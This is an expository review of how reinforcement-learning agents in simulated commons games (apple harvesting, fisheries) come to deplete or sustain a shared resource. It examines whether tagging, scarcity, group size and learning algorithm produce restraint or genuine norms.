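# Environmental conditions under which learning agents acquire norms for managing a commons

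## Shared resources, learning agents and what counts as a norm

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, grazing land and groundwater are the usual examples. People who share a commons sometimes exhaust it and sometimes sustain it for generations. Researchers have studied the same problem with artificial agents that learn by trial and error, to find out which conditions lead them to exhaust the resource, which lead them to limit their use, and whether that restraint counts as a norm.

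*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a shared resource by its stock and its flow, the new growth, which depends on the stock. In a lake fished by four boats, the stock is the fish in the water. Suppose the lake can hold 1,000 tonnes and a stock of $x$ tonnes grows by $0.4x(1 - x/1000)$ tonnes a year. Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed and when the lake is nearly full. It peaks at 100 tonnes a year when the stock is 500 tonnes, so each boat can land 25 tonnes a year indefinitely at that level. If each lands 40 instead, the stock falls to 440 tonnes after one year and 379 after two, and in the seventh year the boats find less than 60 tonnes and empty the lake. By then they have caught 1,019 tonnes. A fleet landing 25 tonnes per boat would not pass that total until its eleventh year.

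Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, used a pasture open to all to explain why people tend to ruin a shared resource. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

Suppose taking an extra tonne of fish reduces the future catch of the $n$ boats by $D$ tonnes in total, spread evenly. The boat that takes it gains $1 - D/n$, and the others lose $D(n-1)/n$ between them. If $D$ is below 1, the extra tonne does no net harm. If $D$ is above $n$, even the boat that takes it loses. The tragedy occurs between these values, where the boat gains but the group loses. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, give three marks of a social dilemma: the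 uncooperative choice always benefits the individual, it always harms the others, and it harms them by more than it benefits the individual. On the lake, all three hold exactly when $D$ is between 1 and $n$. When the lake is nearly full of fish, $D$ is small because the fish had little room to multiply anyway.

Hardin's remedies were private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", mainly through law and taxes. Field studies, especially Elinor Ostrom's, found communities that had created such arrangements themselves.

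### How an independent learner works

An independent learner is a program that learns only from its own observations and rewards. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a common type, which keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each action it could take in a given situation. After acting, the program shifts that estimate towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the situation it now faces. Early in training it acts at random. Later it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but still acts at random about a tenth of the time.

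Such a learner starts with no knowledge of how fish breed. It does no reasoning about what the other boats are learning either; they are part of its surroundings, like the weather, except that these surroundings keep changing as the others learn. What it tries to maximise is its expected discounted return:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. On the lake, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per year, a boat's share of the sustainable catch is worth 250 tonnes today, and its share of the catch from emptying the lake over seven years is worth about 195. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the sustainable share is worth 125 tonnes and the other 151, so even a sole owner choosing between the two plans would empty the lake. Leibo and colleagues set $\gamma$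 to 0.99 per time step by default, as do Perolat and colleagues. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent.

A high discount factor alone does not ensure that agents learn restraint. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes two separate obstacles. The agents have to learn restraint as a group, and each has to connect a catch today with a shortage much later, which learning algorithms do slowly and with many errors.

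### Sequential social dilemmas

Game theorists often reduce a dilemma to one choice by two players, cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it: $R$ for each player when both cooperate, $P$ for each when both defect, $S$ for a cooperator whose partner defects, and $T$ for the defector in that pair. The game is a social dilemma when

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator;
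3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, with for instance $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, has both greed and fear.

On a lake, cooperation is a property of a policy, the whole rule that an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, rather than of a single choice. A catch of 30 tonnes is modest when the lake is full and ruinous when it is almost empty, and a crew that stays in port on Monday may only be mending its nets to fish on Tuesday. Leibo and colleagues take a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, run them against each other, and use the long-run discounted payoffs as $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the four inequalities hold from some starting state. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected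 Leadership* (2026) applies the same test to a commons that language models harvest.

The researcher still has to decide which policies count as cooperative, usually by setting thresholds on some measured behaviour. Policies between the thresholds count as neither cooperation nor defection. The choice of behaviour determines what "defection" means. In Gathering, a two-player game of collecting apples, Leibo and colleagues measured how often an agent fired a beam that removes its rival, so "defection" there means aggression, not overharvesting.

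### Reading a Schelling diagram

With more than two players, a table of every combination of choices soon becomes unwieldy. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, instead drew a curve for each of two choices, showing its payoff against the number of other people who choose restraint. Here is an invented example with five boats. The last column adds a punishment, in which each restrained boat reduces an overfishing boat's payoff by 1 unit.

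| Other boats that hold back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from overfishing | Payoff from overfishing, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 9 |

Without punishment, a boat earns 3 more by overfishing in every row, so a self-interested boat overfishes whatever the others do. All five boats then earn 5 each, though they could have earned 10. The gap in the top row is called fear, and the gap in the bottom row is called greed. Hughes and colleagues define the dilemma for any number of players by two conditions. First, each player must earn more when everyone shows restraint than when everyone overfishes, and more than they would by showing restraint while the others overfish. Second, overfishing must earn a player more than restraint when few others show restraint, when many do, or in both cases.

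Schelling also asked how small a coalition can be and still gain from restraint, even if everyone outside it defects. In the example, the minimum is three boats, which earn 6 each instead of 5, while the two outside earn 11. Such a coalition may not exist. In Schelling's case of whaling, enough unrestrained ships can leave the restrained ones no better off, however many ships show restraint.

Punishment changes the shape of the problem. A boat among four restrained ones now does better to hold back, 10 against 9, yet a boat among four overfishing ones still does better to overfish. The lake has two stable outcomes, and which one the fleet reaches depends on where it starts. (The example leaves out what punishing costs the boats that do it, which is a serious omission.)

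Nobody knows the curves for a simulation beforehand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated theirs by barring some agents from picking apples where few were left, training the whole group, and recording what the restricted and unrestricted agents earned.

### Four measures of the outcome

One agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, since one boat may land more fish because the others land fewer. Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of how the group is doing. Let $N$ agents play an episode (one run of the game) of $H$ steps, and let $R_i$ now stand for agent $i$'s total reward.

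Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. (Their text calls it an average over players, but the formula divides the group total by the length of the episode.)

$$\text{Efficiency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R_i}{H}\right]$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

$$\text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i} R_i}$$

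Four boats with equal catches score 1. If one boat takes everything, the score is 0.25, because the lowest possible value for $N$ boats is $1/N$.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, where $t_i$ is the mean step at which agent $i$ received one:

$$\text{Sustainability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t_i\right]$$

In a 1,000-step episode, a steady harvest scores about 500, and one that takes the last fish at step 200 scores about 100. Because the measure tracks the timing of the harvest rather than the stock, a group that waited and then stripped the lake in the final steps would score very well.

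Peace is the average number of agents in play at any step, where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is sitting out a time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Peace} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NH - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\right]}{H}$$

A low figure is ambiguous. Agents may be fighting over fish, or they may be punishing the ones that take too many.

### Restraint, convention and norm

Restraint means harvesting below the rate that exhausts the resource, whatever the reason. Good scores on all four measures can establish only restraint. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) use the example of child marriage to argue that a widespread human custom may be each family's separate calculation, a habit, a moral conviction, a convention or a social norm, and that observing the practice does not reveal which.

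A convention is a shared pattern that each agent follows because the others do, such as driving on the right. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) express this as a counterfactual in which replacing an actor's memories of what people did with memories of something else changes its behaviour to match. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that precedent alone cannot hold back behaviour that individuals otherwise favour. This matters a great deal for a commons such as a fishery, where a convention can settle which boat goes out on which day but cannot stop a crew from taking 40 tonnes when 40 pays better than 25.

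A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by sanctioning those who break it. A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another in response to what it did. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the forbidden act must remain physically possible, so a locked harbour is not a norm. Leibo and colleagues require the pattern of sanctioning to hold among strangers, which rules out retaliation between two crews who know each other.

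Bicchieri and colleagues instead define a norm through beliefs. People comply because they expect others to comply and expect others to think they should. This definition suits surveys of people but is hard to apply to an agent that holds little more than estimates of future reward. For such agents, the definition by sanctions is the workable one.

Suppose four lakes each hold 500 tonnes of fish after ten years of fishing. On the first, the crews have small nets and could not catch more if they tried. If they had bigger nets, the stock would fall. The second belongs to a single crew, which spares the fish because it alone will catch them later. If three more boats were let in, it would no longer have that reason. On the third, the boats go out on alternate days to avoid tangling their lines, and if most of them swapped days, the rest would follow. On the fourth, crews cut the nets of anyone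 who lands more than 25 tonnes. If they stopped doing this, landings should rise after a while.

The last test is necessary but not sufficient. Perolat and colleagues let agents tag one another, which removes the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps, and found that harvesting was much less sustainable without tagging. But tagging also reduces the number of agents harvesting at any moment, which relieves the stock even if the tagged agents had done nothing wrong. We therefore also need to know whether overfishers are tagged more often than restrained agents in the same position. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) provide a way to measure this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Whenever one agent is in range to punish another, the researchers record a disapproval if it does and an approval if it does not, so the rate of punishment can be compared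 across kinds of behaviour.

When every agent obeys a norm, there are no punishments to count, so to test for the norm the experimenter has to introduce an agent that overfishes and watch how the others respond.

### Four conditions as experimental settings

In a laboratory experiment, researchers change one condition and hold the others fixed. Kopelman and colleagues describe a ten-season fishing game in which every group gets the same instructions but only some may talk after the fifth season. In a simulation, the experimenter changes a parameter and trains the agents again.

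Researchers can measure scarcity by the starting stock or the speed of regrowth. Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to reappear after an agent picked it.

Locality is how far the effects of a harvest reach. The experimenter can vary it by changing the distance over which remaining apples help new ones grow, or by adding walls that make part of the map easy to defend. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) builds locality into a network in which each node is both an individual and a local pool of the resource.

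"Repetition" can refer to the length of an episode, the discount factor, or whether the same agents meet again, and these are easy to confuse. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, the apples reset after 1,000 steps, when the episode ends. If the agents deplete the apples, the damage lasts only until then, but the agents keep what they have learned across thousands of episodes.

Group size is perhaps the easiest setting to misinterpret, though it looks the simplest, because changing it can also change other conditions. In the commons game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each of $n$ players takes either an equal share of the stock, $x/n$ (defection), or half of that (restraint). The remainder $x'$ then grows to $x' + 2x'(1 - x'/k)$, up to a capacity $k$. A full stock recovers completely if every player shows restraint and is permanently destroyed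 in one round if every player defects. A single defector leaves 84 per cent of capacity for the next round in a group of four, and 99.5 per cent in a group of a hundred. Adding players to this game therefore reduces each one's effect on the stock without raising the group's total demand. On the lake, a fifth boat landing 25 tonnes pushes the catch above the 100 tonnes that the fish can replace, so adding it also changes scarcity unless the lake grows too.

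## What self-interested learners do with a renewable resource

Most later experiments on this subject build on the commons game of Perolat and colleagues. Agents move around a grid collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1. At every step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a tagging beam five squares wide. A hit removes the target from the game for 25 steps. It doesn't directly change any agent's reward, but the shooter loses some harvesting time by chasing and aiming, and the target loses the apples it would have picked while it was out. Each agent sees only the area reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side.

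### How the apples grow back

Apples grow at fixed positions. The chance that an empty position produces an apple at the next step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is 0.1 with five or more apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none.

In a plus-shaped patch of five positions, far from any other apples, each position is within two squares of the other four, so every empty position has the same chance of regrowing an apple.

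| Apples left | Gaps | Chance per gap, per step | New apples per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The patch yields most when three apples stay on it. An agent that stood beside it for a whole 1,000-step episode and always left three would collect about 100 apples. If it always left only one, it would collect a little over 40. If it took all five at the start, it would get only those five, because a bare patch stays bare until the map resets at the end of the episode.

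The dilemma arises over the last apple in a patch. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the future growth from sparing that apple is worth about 4 apples today, so an agent with the patch to itself should leave it. But if five agents split the new growth equally, each one's share is worth only 0.8 apples, less than the 1 apple an agent gets by eating it now. Sparing the apple is also pointless unless the other four agents spare it too.

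A single agent does learn to harvest sustainably. Perolat and colleagues trained one on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The trained agent's returns rose steadily, and it ended up following a route close to the best possible. So this kind of learner can connect picking apples now with a shortage later, at least when it is the only one affected by the shortage.

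### Plenty, collapse and recovery

With a group of agents on a large open map, learning went through three phases.

The first phase lasted until about episode 900. At first the agents wandered at random and picked apples when they came across them, which left the apples plenty of time to regrow. The group's total harvest in these early episodes was close to the highest it ever reached. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches and to stop using the beam, since removing a rival gains an agent nothing when apples are plentiful.

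Then, in a second phase, the stock collapsed. The agents had become good at harvesting, and they all picked as fast as they could, so the apples had no time to recover. At the height of this phase, the map was bare by about the middle of the episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when its members acted at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. It eventually rose slightly above its original level, and apples now lasted through the whole episode.

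These episode numbers depend on the set-up. Perolat and colleagues had their agents choose every action at random at first and lowered the random share to a tenth over training, which partly determined how long the early wandering phase lasted.

The recovery came from agents using the beam to tag one another. When apples are scarce, tagging a rival may leave the shooter an apple the rival would have taken, so firing becomes worthwhile. The agents first learned to tag one another where hardly any apples were left, then where apples were increasingly plentiful. As tagging spread, the number of agents in play fell and the harvest rose. A tagged agent is away for 25 steps, so in a group of twelve, one hit every five steps would keep five agents out on average. The remaining agents can then pick freely without exhausting the apples. Perolat and colleagues attribute the group's escape from the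 tragedy to its effective size falling below what the map could support.

The control run without tagging supports this, because the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. Without a way to remove competitors, they did not learn restraint through trial and error.

The control cannot show, however, whether the beam also deterred overharvesting or only reduced the number of agents harvesting. A run in which the game removed agents at random, as often as the beam did, would separate the two effects, but Perolat and colleagues do not report one. If the apples lasted just as well under random removal, deterrence would have played no part.

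### Is the tagging a norm?

Tagging meets the first criterion for a norm, since sustainability drops when agents can no longer tag each other. The rest of the evidence suggests that the agents are simply fighting, and that this preserves the apples as a side effect.

Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram in which each agent chooses between a policy that tags and one that does not. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many other agents refrained, so every agent tags at equilibrium. However, the group's average return is highest when seven agents do not tag. Some tagging protects the apples, but further tagging presumably lowers the average return because agents pick no apples during a time-out and few while aiming.

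The incentives had changed during training. In the diagram for episode 500, before the collapse, each further agent that gave up tagging lowered the returns of everyone else. By episode 3,000, once more than five agents had given up tagging, each further one raised the returns of the taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. A likely reason is that taggers benefit from a competitor that does not tag them back, while the other non-taggers only face more competition for apples.

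Tagging differs from the punishment in the earlier fishing example, which fell only on boats that overfished. In the commons game, a tag penalizes the target equally whether it has just eaten the last apple in a patch or carefully left four. The diagram also does not compare sparing harvesters with greedy ones, so it can show that tagging benefits an agent but not that restraint does.

The trend in tagging over training also doesn't fit a norm. In the commons game, tagging kept increasing while the stock recovered, and it spread to places where apples were abundant and there was less to punish. If agents were punishing overharvesting and the others were learning to avoid punishment, tags should become rarer as behaviour improves, though they would not vanish, since the agents still act at random some of the time.

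A record of who gets tagged would settle the matter. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to providing one, in a recreation of the game with ten agents. An agent's reputation falls when others see it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. Everyone in sight also loses reputation when an observer sees no apples. Wu measured the share of shots aimed at agents with a bad reputation. This share was lower among agents rewarded only for apples than in any of three groups whose rewards also depended on their own reputation. That is consistent with agents shooting at whoever is competing with them, but a comparison between groups does not show that the agents rewarded only for apples targeted those with a bad reputation no more often than chance. These agents also never recovered from overharvesting, so their tagging may differ from the kind that rescued the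 apples in 2017.

In the commons game, the agents kept harvesting as fast as they could, but fewer of them harvested at a time. On this evidence, the recovery was not due to a norm, and mostly not due to restraint either. When only one agent had the beam, it kept others out of a territory and harvested sustainably there, but this was again the restraint of a sole owner.

### Other learning algorithms

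The 2017 agents learned by deep Q-learning (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate future rewards. DQN is off-policy, meaning that an agent stores its past experience and keeps learning from it after its behaviour has changed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now the more common choice, is on-policy. It adjusts the agent's behaviour directly and in small steps, using a recent batch of experience that it then discards.

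This difference may determine whether the apples come back. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained agents on the commons game with both methods. With PPO, the agents overharvested and stayed in the collapsed state, and neither longer training nor changing the algorithm's settings helped. With DQN, Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and the later recovery, though DQN needed far more training steps to settle. They show only one DQN run, which is weak evidence for a general difference between the two methods.

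They suggest that the collapse reinforces itself under PPO. Once all the agents are overharvesting, each new batch of experience comes from a depleted map, and a PPO agent learns only from that batch. A DQN agent can still learn from experience it stored before the collapse.

This explanation is probably partly right, but it needs refining. The map resets at the start of each episode, so even a PPO agent well into the collapse regularly sees plenty of apples, but it no longer sees them survive late into an episode. A DQN agent's old records come from a time when the other agents behaved differently, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen now.

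Exploration could explain the difference just as well. In the 2017 set-up, a tenth of an agent's actions were still random at the end of training, spread over eight possible actions. Each agent therefore fired the tagging beam by chance about 12 times in 1,000 steps, even if it had never been useful before. The agents were still trying the beam when scarcity made it worth using. PPO does not guarantee a minimum rate of random actions. If a PPO agent learns early that tagging brings no benefit, it may almost never tag again, and so never find out that tagging has become useful. Caftory and colleagues gave their PPO agents a bonus for varied behaviour, but cut it to a tenth of its starting size during training. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

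The results from Wu's plain learners count against the first explanation and, to some extent, the second. These agents also used DQN and had a beam that put others in time-out. Wu trained them for 10,000 episodes in each of ten independent runs, more than six times as long as the 2017 agents took to start recovering. The average return per agent peaked near 67 apples early in training and then declined to about 50. The sustainability score fell from about 480, which is close to an even harvest over a 1,000-step episode, to about 260. Neither measure recovered, so stored experience is evidently not enough to produce a recovery.

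Wu's version differs from the original in several other ways. For example, the agents see only five squares in each direction, which may make it harder to find a target and notice that a distant patch is running out. It is unclear which of the differences matter.

Not all of the other recent results that look like failures to recover test the same thing. In the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, which has the same kind of density-dependent regrowth, plain learners trained with A3C, an on-policy method, also failed to reach a good outcome for the group. But the beam in that game fines the target instead of removing it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, likewise trained seven PPO agents with a beam that takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. The plain agents collected half as much as agents trained to value the others' outcomes,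 and ate their apples about four times earlier in the episode on average. A fine might deter overharvesting, but it doesn't remove anyone from the map, so the agents in these two studies could not recover the way the 2017 agents did, whatever algorithm they used.

| Experiment | Algorithm | Effect of the beam | Outcome for plain learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | DQN | Time-out | Collapse, then recovery |
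| Caftory and colleagues | DQN | Time-out | Collapse, then recovery (one run) |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Time-out | Collapse, no recovery |
| Wu | DQN | Time-out | Decline, no recovery (ten runs) |
| Hughes and colleagues | A3C | Fine | Poor outcome for the group |
| Mohamed and colleagues | PPO | Fine | Early overharvesting |

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in Harvest with independent actor-critic learners, a family that includes PPO and A3C. The group's reward peaked, then fell and settled well below that level, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) kept the original 25-step time-out and used twelve agents with a simpler on-policy method. Over 20 runs, those agents harvested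 less sustainably than agents that could pass rewards and penalties to one another, but episodes lasted only 250 steps, so a single time-out took up a tenth of the game. In *SocialJax*, the benchmark suite of Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), PPO agents rewarded for their own harvests scored 67 on an open map, against 420 for agents rewarded according to the group's total.

The collapse is well replicated, appearing under several algorithms and in code written by different groups. The evidence for recovery is much weaker. Agents with DQN and a time-out beam have recovered, but Wu's agents had both and did not. The later results suggest that, at least for agents that care only about their own harvest, Perolat and colleagues were too hopeful in concluding that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons.

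PPO agents can sometimes sustain the resource. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one PPO agent in a similar apple game, then added others one at a time, continuing the training after each addition. In all five runs, groups of two to four sustained the apple supply. The harvest collapsed with five or more agents. These agents had learned sustainable habits alone or in small groups before the competition grew, whereas Caftory and colleagues' agents faced one another from the beginning. This difference, like the algorithm and the number of agents, may help explain the different outcomes.

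### Changing the reward

Caftory and colleagues also asked whether PPO agents could escape the collapse if their reward came from something other than apples. This helps show what the failed runs lacked. If the agents still stripped the map, PPO might be unable to learn restraint at all.

Their method, multi-agent reward prediction, works as follows. The agents play an episode, and a program scores it as a whole, for example by the group's total harvest. A second network, shared by all the agents, learns to predict a reward for each action from what the acting agent could see. It trains on pairs of episodes. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in episodes $x$ and $y$, the network's estimate of the probability that $x$ is the better one is

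$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

With sums of 12 and 10, for instance, the network predicts an 88 per cent chance that $x$ is better. Training adjusts the predictions until they agree with the scores, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely. Each agent then learns by PPO as before, but maximises the predicted reward instead of its own count of apples.

The agents escaped the collapse and settled into a sustainable harvest. Caftory and colleagues tested two versions, running each five times. In the first, the network compared the combined records of all the agents in an episode. It came to predict a lower reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides. It learned the relevant part of the regrowth rule from the scores of whole episodes, without being given the rule.

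In the second version, the network took one agent's record at a time as input, labelled with the score of the episode it came from. These agents recovered too, but the network's predictions did not differ reliably between isolated apples and well-surrounded ones. So the agents could harvest sustainably without a reward that tracked the regrowth rule, and it is not obvious what in the predicted reward kept them from overharvesting.

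In the second version, the group's total harvest improved while the agents' shares of it became steadily less equal. When Caftory and colleagues scored episodes by harvest multiplied by equality, the collapse at first got worse, but the agents later kept both harvest and equality high.

PPO agents can therefore learn to sustain the apples when the reward favours it. In the failed runs, they lacked either an incentive to do so or a way to discover one. But the new reward came from a score of the group's results, which the experimenters chose, so these agents were no longer self-interested in the sense of the original game. Any rule against eating the last apple was in the reward network, and the agents did not have to enforce it on one another.

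## Resource scarcity

In the commons game, tagging became worthwhile only after apples had become scarce. Leibo and colleagues tested the link between scarcity and fighting more directly in their two-agent game, Gathering. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed time after it is picked. An agent hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a set number of steps. As in the commons game, a hit does not itself change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is out.

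Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long time-outs lasted. They trained agents for 40 million steps at each setting and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or time-outs were long, and less aggressive as these delays shortened. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further training changed the firing rate, it nearly always raised it. When apples returned faster than one agent could pick them, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to fire, since a rival did not reduce the number of apples they could collect.

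To find the incentives behind this, Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents from the scarce settings against peaceful ones from the plentiful settings. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed motive arose because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. The fear motive arose because two aggressive agents tended to remove each other in turn, giving each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had them to itself.

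Apples in Gathering regrow however many the agents take, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply. Restraint would even reduce the total harvest, because the delay before an apple regrows starts only when an agent picks it. Gathering is therefore useful for measuring conflict but not depletion. Conflict does not necessarily lead to depletion, and in the commons game fighting helped to preserve the apples.

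Scarcity can also favour cooperation over aggression. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) reports this result in an evolutionary model, where strategies spread by reproduction and no individual learns. Each individual holds one unit of a resource or none. The environment supplies units at a steady rate, and an individual that has one splits in two when it receives another. Random deaths keep the population constant. Cooperators never attack. Defectors that hold a unit attack others at random to steal theirs, and lose their own with probability $q$ in each attack.

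In Requejo and Camacho's model, cooperators die out when supply is plentiful. They survive alongside defectors once the rate of attack divided by the rate of supply exceeds roughly $1/q^3$. Requejo and Camacho attribute this to scarcity leaving few defectors with the resource unit they need to attack. In Gathering, firing takes only time, so an agent that has gone without apples can shoot as well as any other. The effect of scarcity on fighting may therefore depend on whether fighting uses up the scarce resource.

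### A fishery that can run out

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, studied scarcity in a model where harvesters can destroy the stock. They based it on economic models of commercial fisheries. At each step, $N$ harvesters each choose an effort between 0 and a maximum $E$. If their efforts add up to $X_t$ and the stock is $s_t$, their total catch is

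$$H_t = \frac{s_t X_t}{2S}$$

or the whole stock, if the formula gives more than that. $S$ is the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. The same effort therefore catches fewer fish when fish are rare. The fish that remain then breed:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t - H_t)\, e^{\,r\left(1 - (s_t - H_t)/S\right)}$$

When few fish remain, the stock grows by a factor of almost $e^r$ per step, where $r$ is the growth rate. Growth falls to zero as the remaining stock approaches $S$. The harvesters divide the catch in proportion to their effort.

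Suppose everyone fishes at full effort. Together they take a fraction $NE/(2S)$ of the stock at each step. That fraction reaches 1, and they empty the lake in a single step, if

$$S \le \frac{NE}{2}$$

For the stock to survive indefinitely, it has to be able to grow back from a very low level. The fraction left after each catch, multiplied by $e^r$, must therefore be greater than 1. Rearranging this condition gives

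$$S > \frac{e^r N E}{2(e^r - 1)}$$

With $r = 1$, this means that full effort must take less than 63 per cent of the stock per step.

A stock that survives may still produce a poor catch. The same equations imply that, with $r = 1$, the group gets its largest lasting catch, 0.33$S$ per step, by taking 43 per cent of the stock at each step. Full effort takes less than that share only when $S$ is above about $1.16NE$, so above that level restraint has no value even to the group as a whole.

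| With $r = 1$ and $E = 1$ | 8 harvesters | 64 harvesters |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort empties the lake in one step if $S$ is at or below | 4 | 32 |
| Full effort is safe if $S$ is above | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Restraint no longer raises the group's catch if $S$ is above | 9.2 | 73.9 |

If eight harvesters fish a lake with $S = 5$ at full effort, they catch 4 units in the first step, 1.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The stock then falls by almost half at every step, and their total catch stays below 8 units. If they limited themselves to the largest sustainable catch, 1.65 units per step, they would exceed that total in five steps.

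### Scarcity and the number of harvesters

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 independent learners with PPO. Each agent saw only its own last effort and reward, not the stock or the other agents. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the stock fell almost to zero. They trained the agents for up to 5,000 episodes and repeated every setting eight times.

$S$ is set between 0.2 and 1.2 times the level at which full effort becomes safe. This level is proportional to the number of harvesters, so the same multiple gives every group the same stock per harvester. Group size can therefore vary here without making the resource scarcer for each harvester.

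They also trained each group in a second version, in which all the agents could see a counter. It cycled through as many values as there were agents, started from a random value, and had no connection to the fish. Each cell in the table gives the average length of a run without the counter, followed by the average with it.

| Stock level (1 = full effort is safe) | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
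|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 25 / 277 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 491 | 6 / 474 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 0.5 | 500 / 500 | 463 / 500 | 482 / 500 | 240 / 496 | 2 / 120 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.6 | 500 / 500 | 499 / 499 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 496 | 2 / 438 | 3 / 7 |
| 0.7 | 500 / 500 | 499 / 500 | 499 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 71 / 500 | 10 / 31 |
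| 0.8 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 201 / 500 | 22 / 67 |
| 0.9 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 275 / 500 | 53 / 500 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |

In small groups, the change from collapse to survival is abrupt. Without the signal, eight agents last 11 steps at a level of 0.4 and 482 at 0.5. (Intermediate averages, such as 240 steps for 16 agents, probably combine runs that lasted with runs that collapsed early.)

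Groups of up to 16 agents learned restraint. At a level of 0.6, full effort would empty the lake in one step, yet these groups kept the lake stocked for almost the whole run without any signal. With four agents and a level of 0.5, each agent fished at about 40 per cent of maximum effort on average, compared with the best steady effort of 34 per cent.

Without the signal, the larger groups of 32 or 64 agents reliably kept the lake alive only at levels of 1.0 and above, where this required no restraint. At 1.0, practically all of them fished at high effort.

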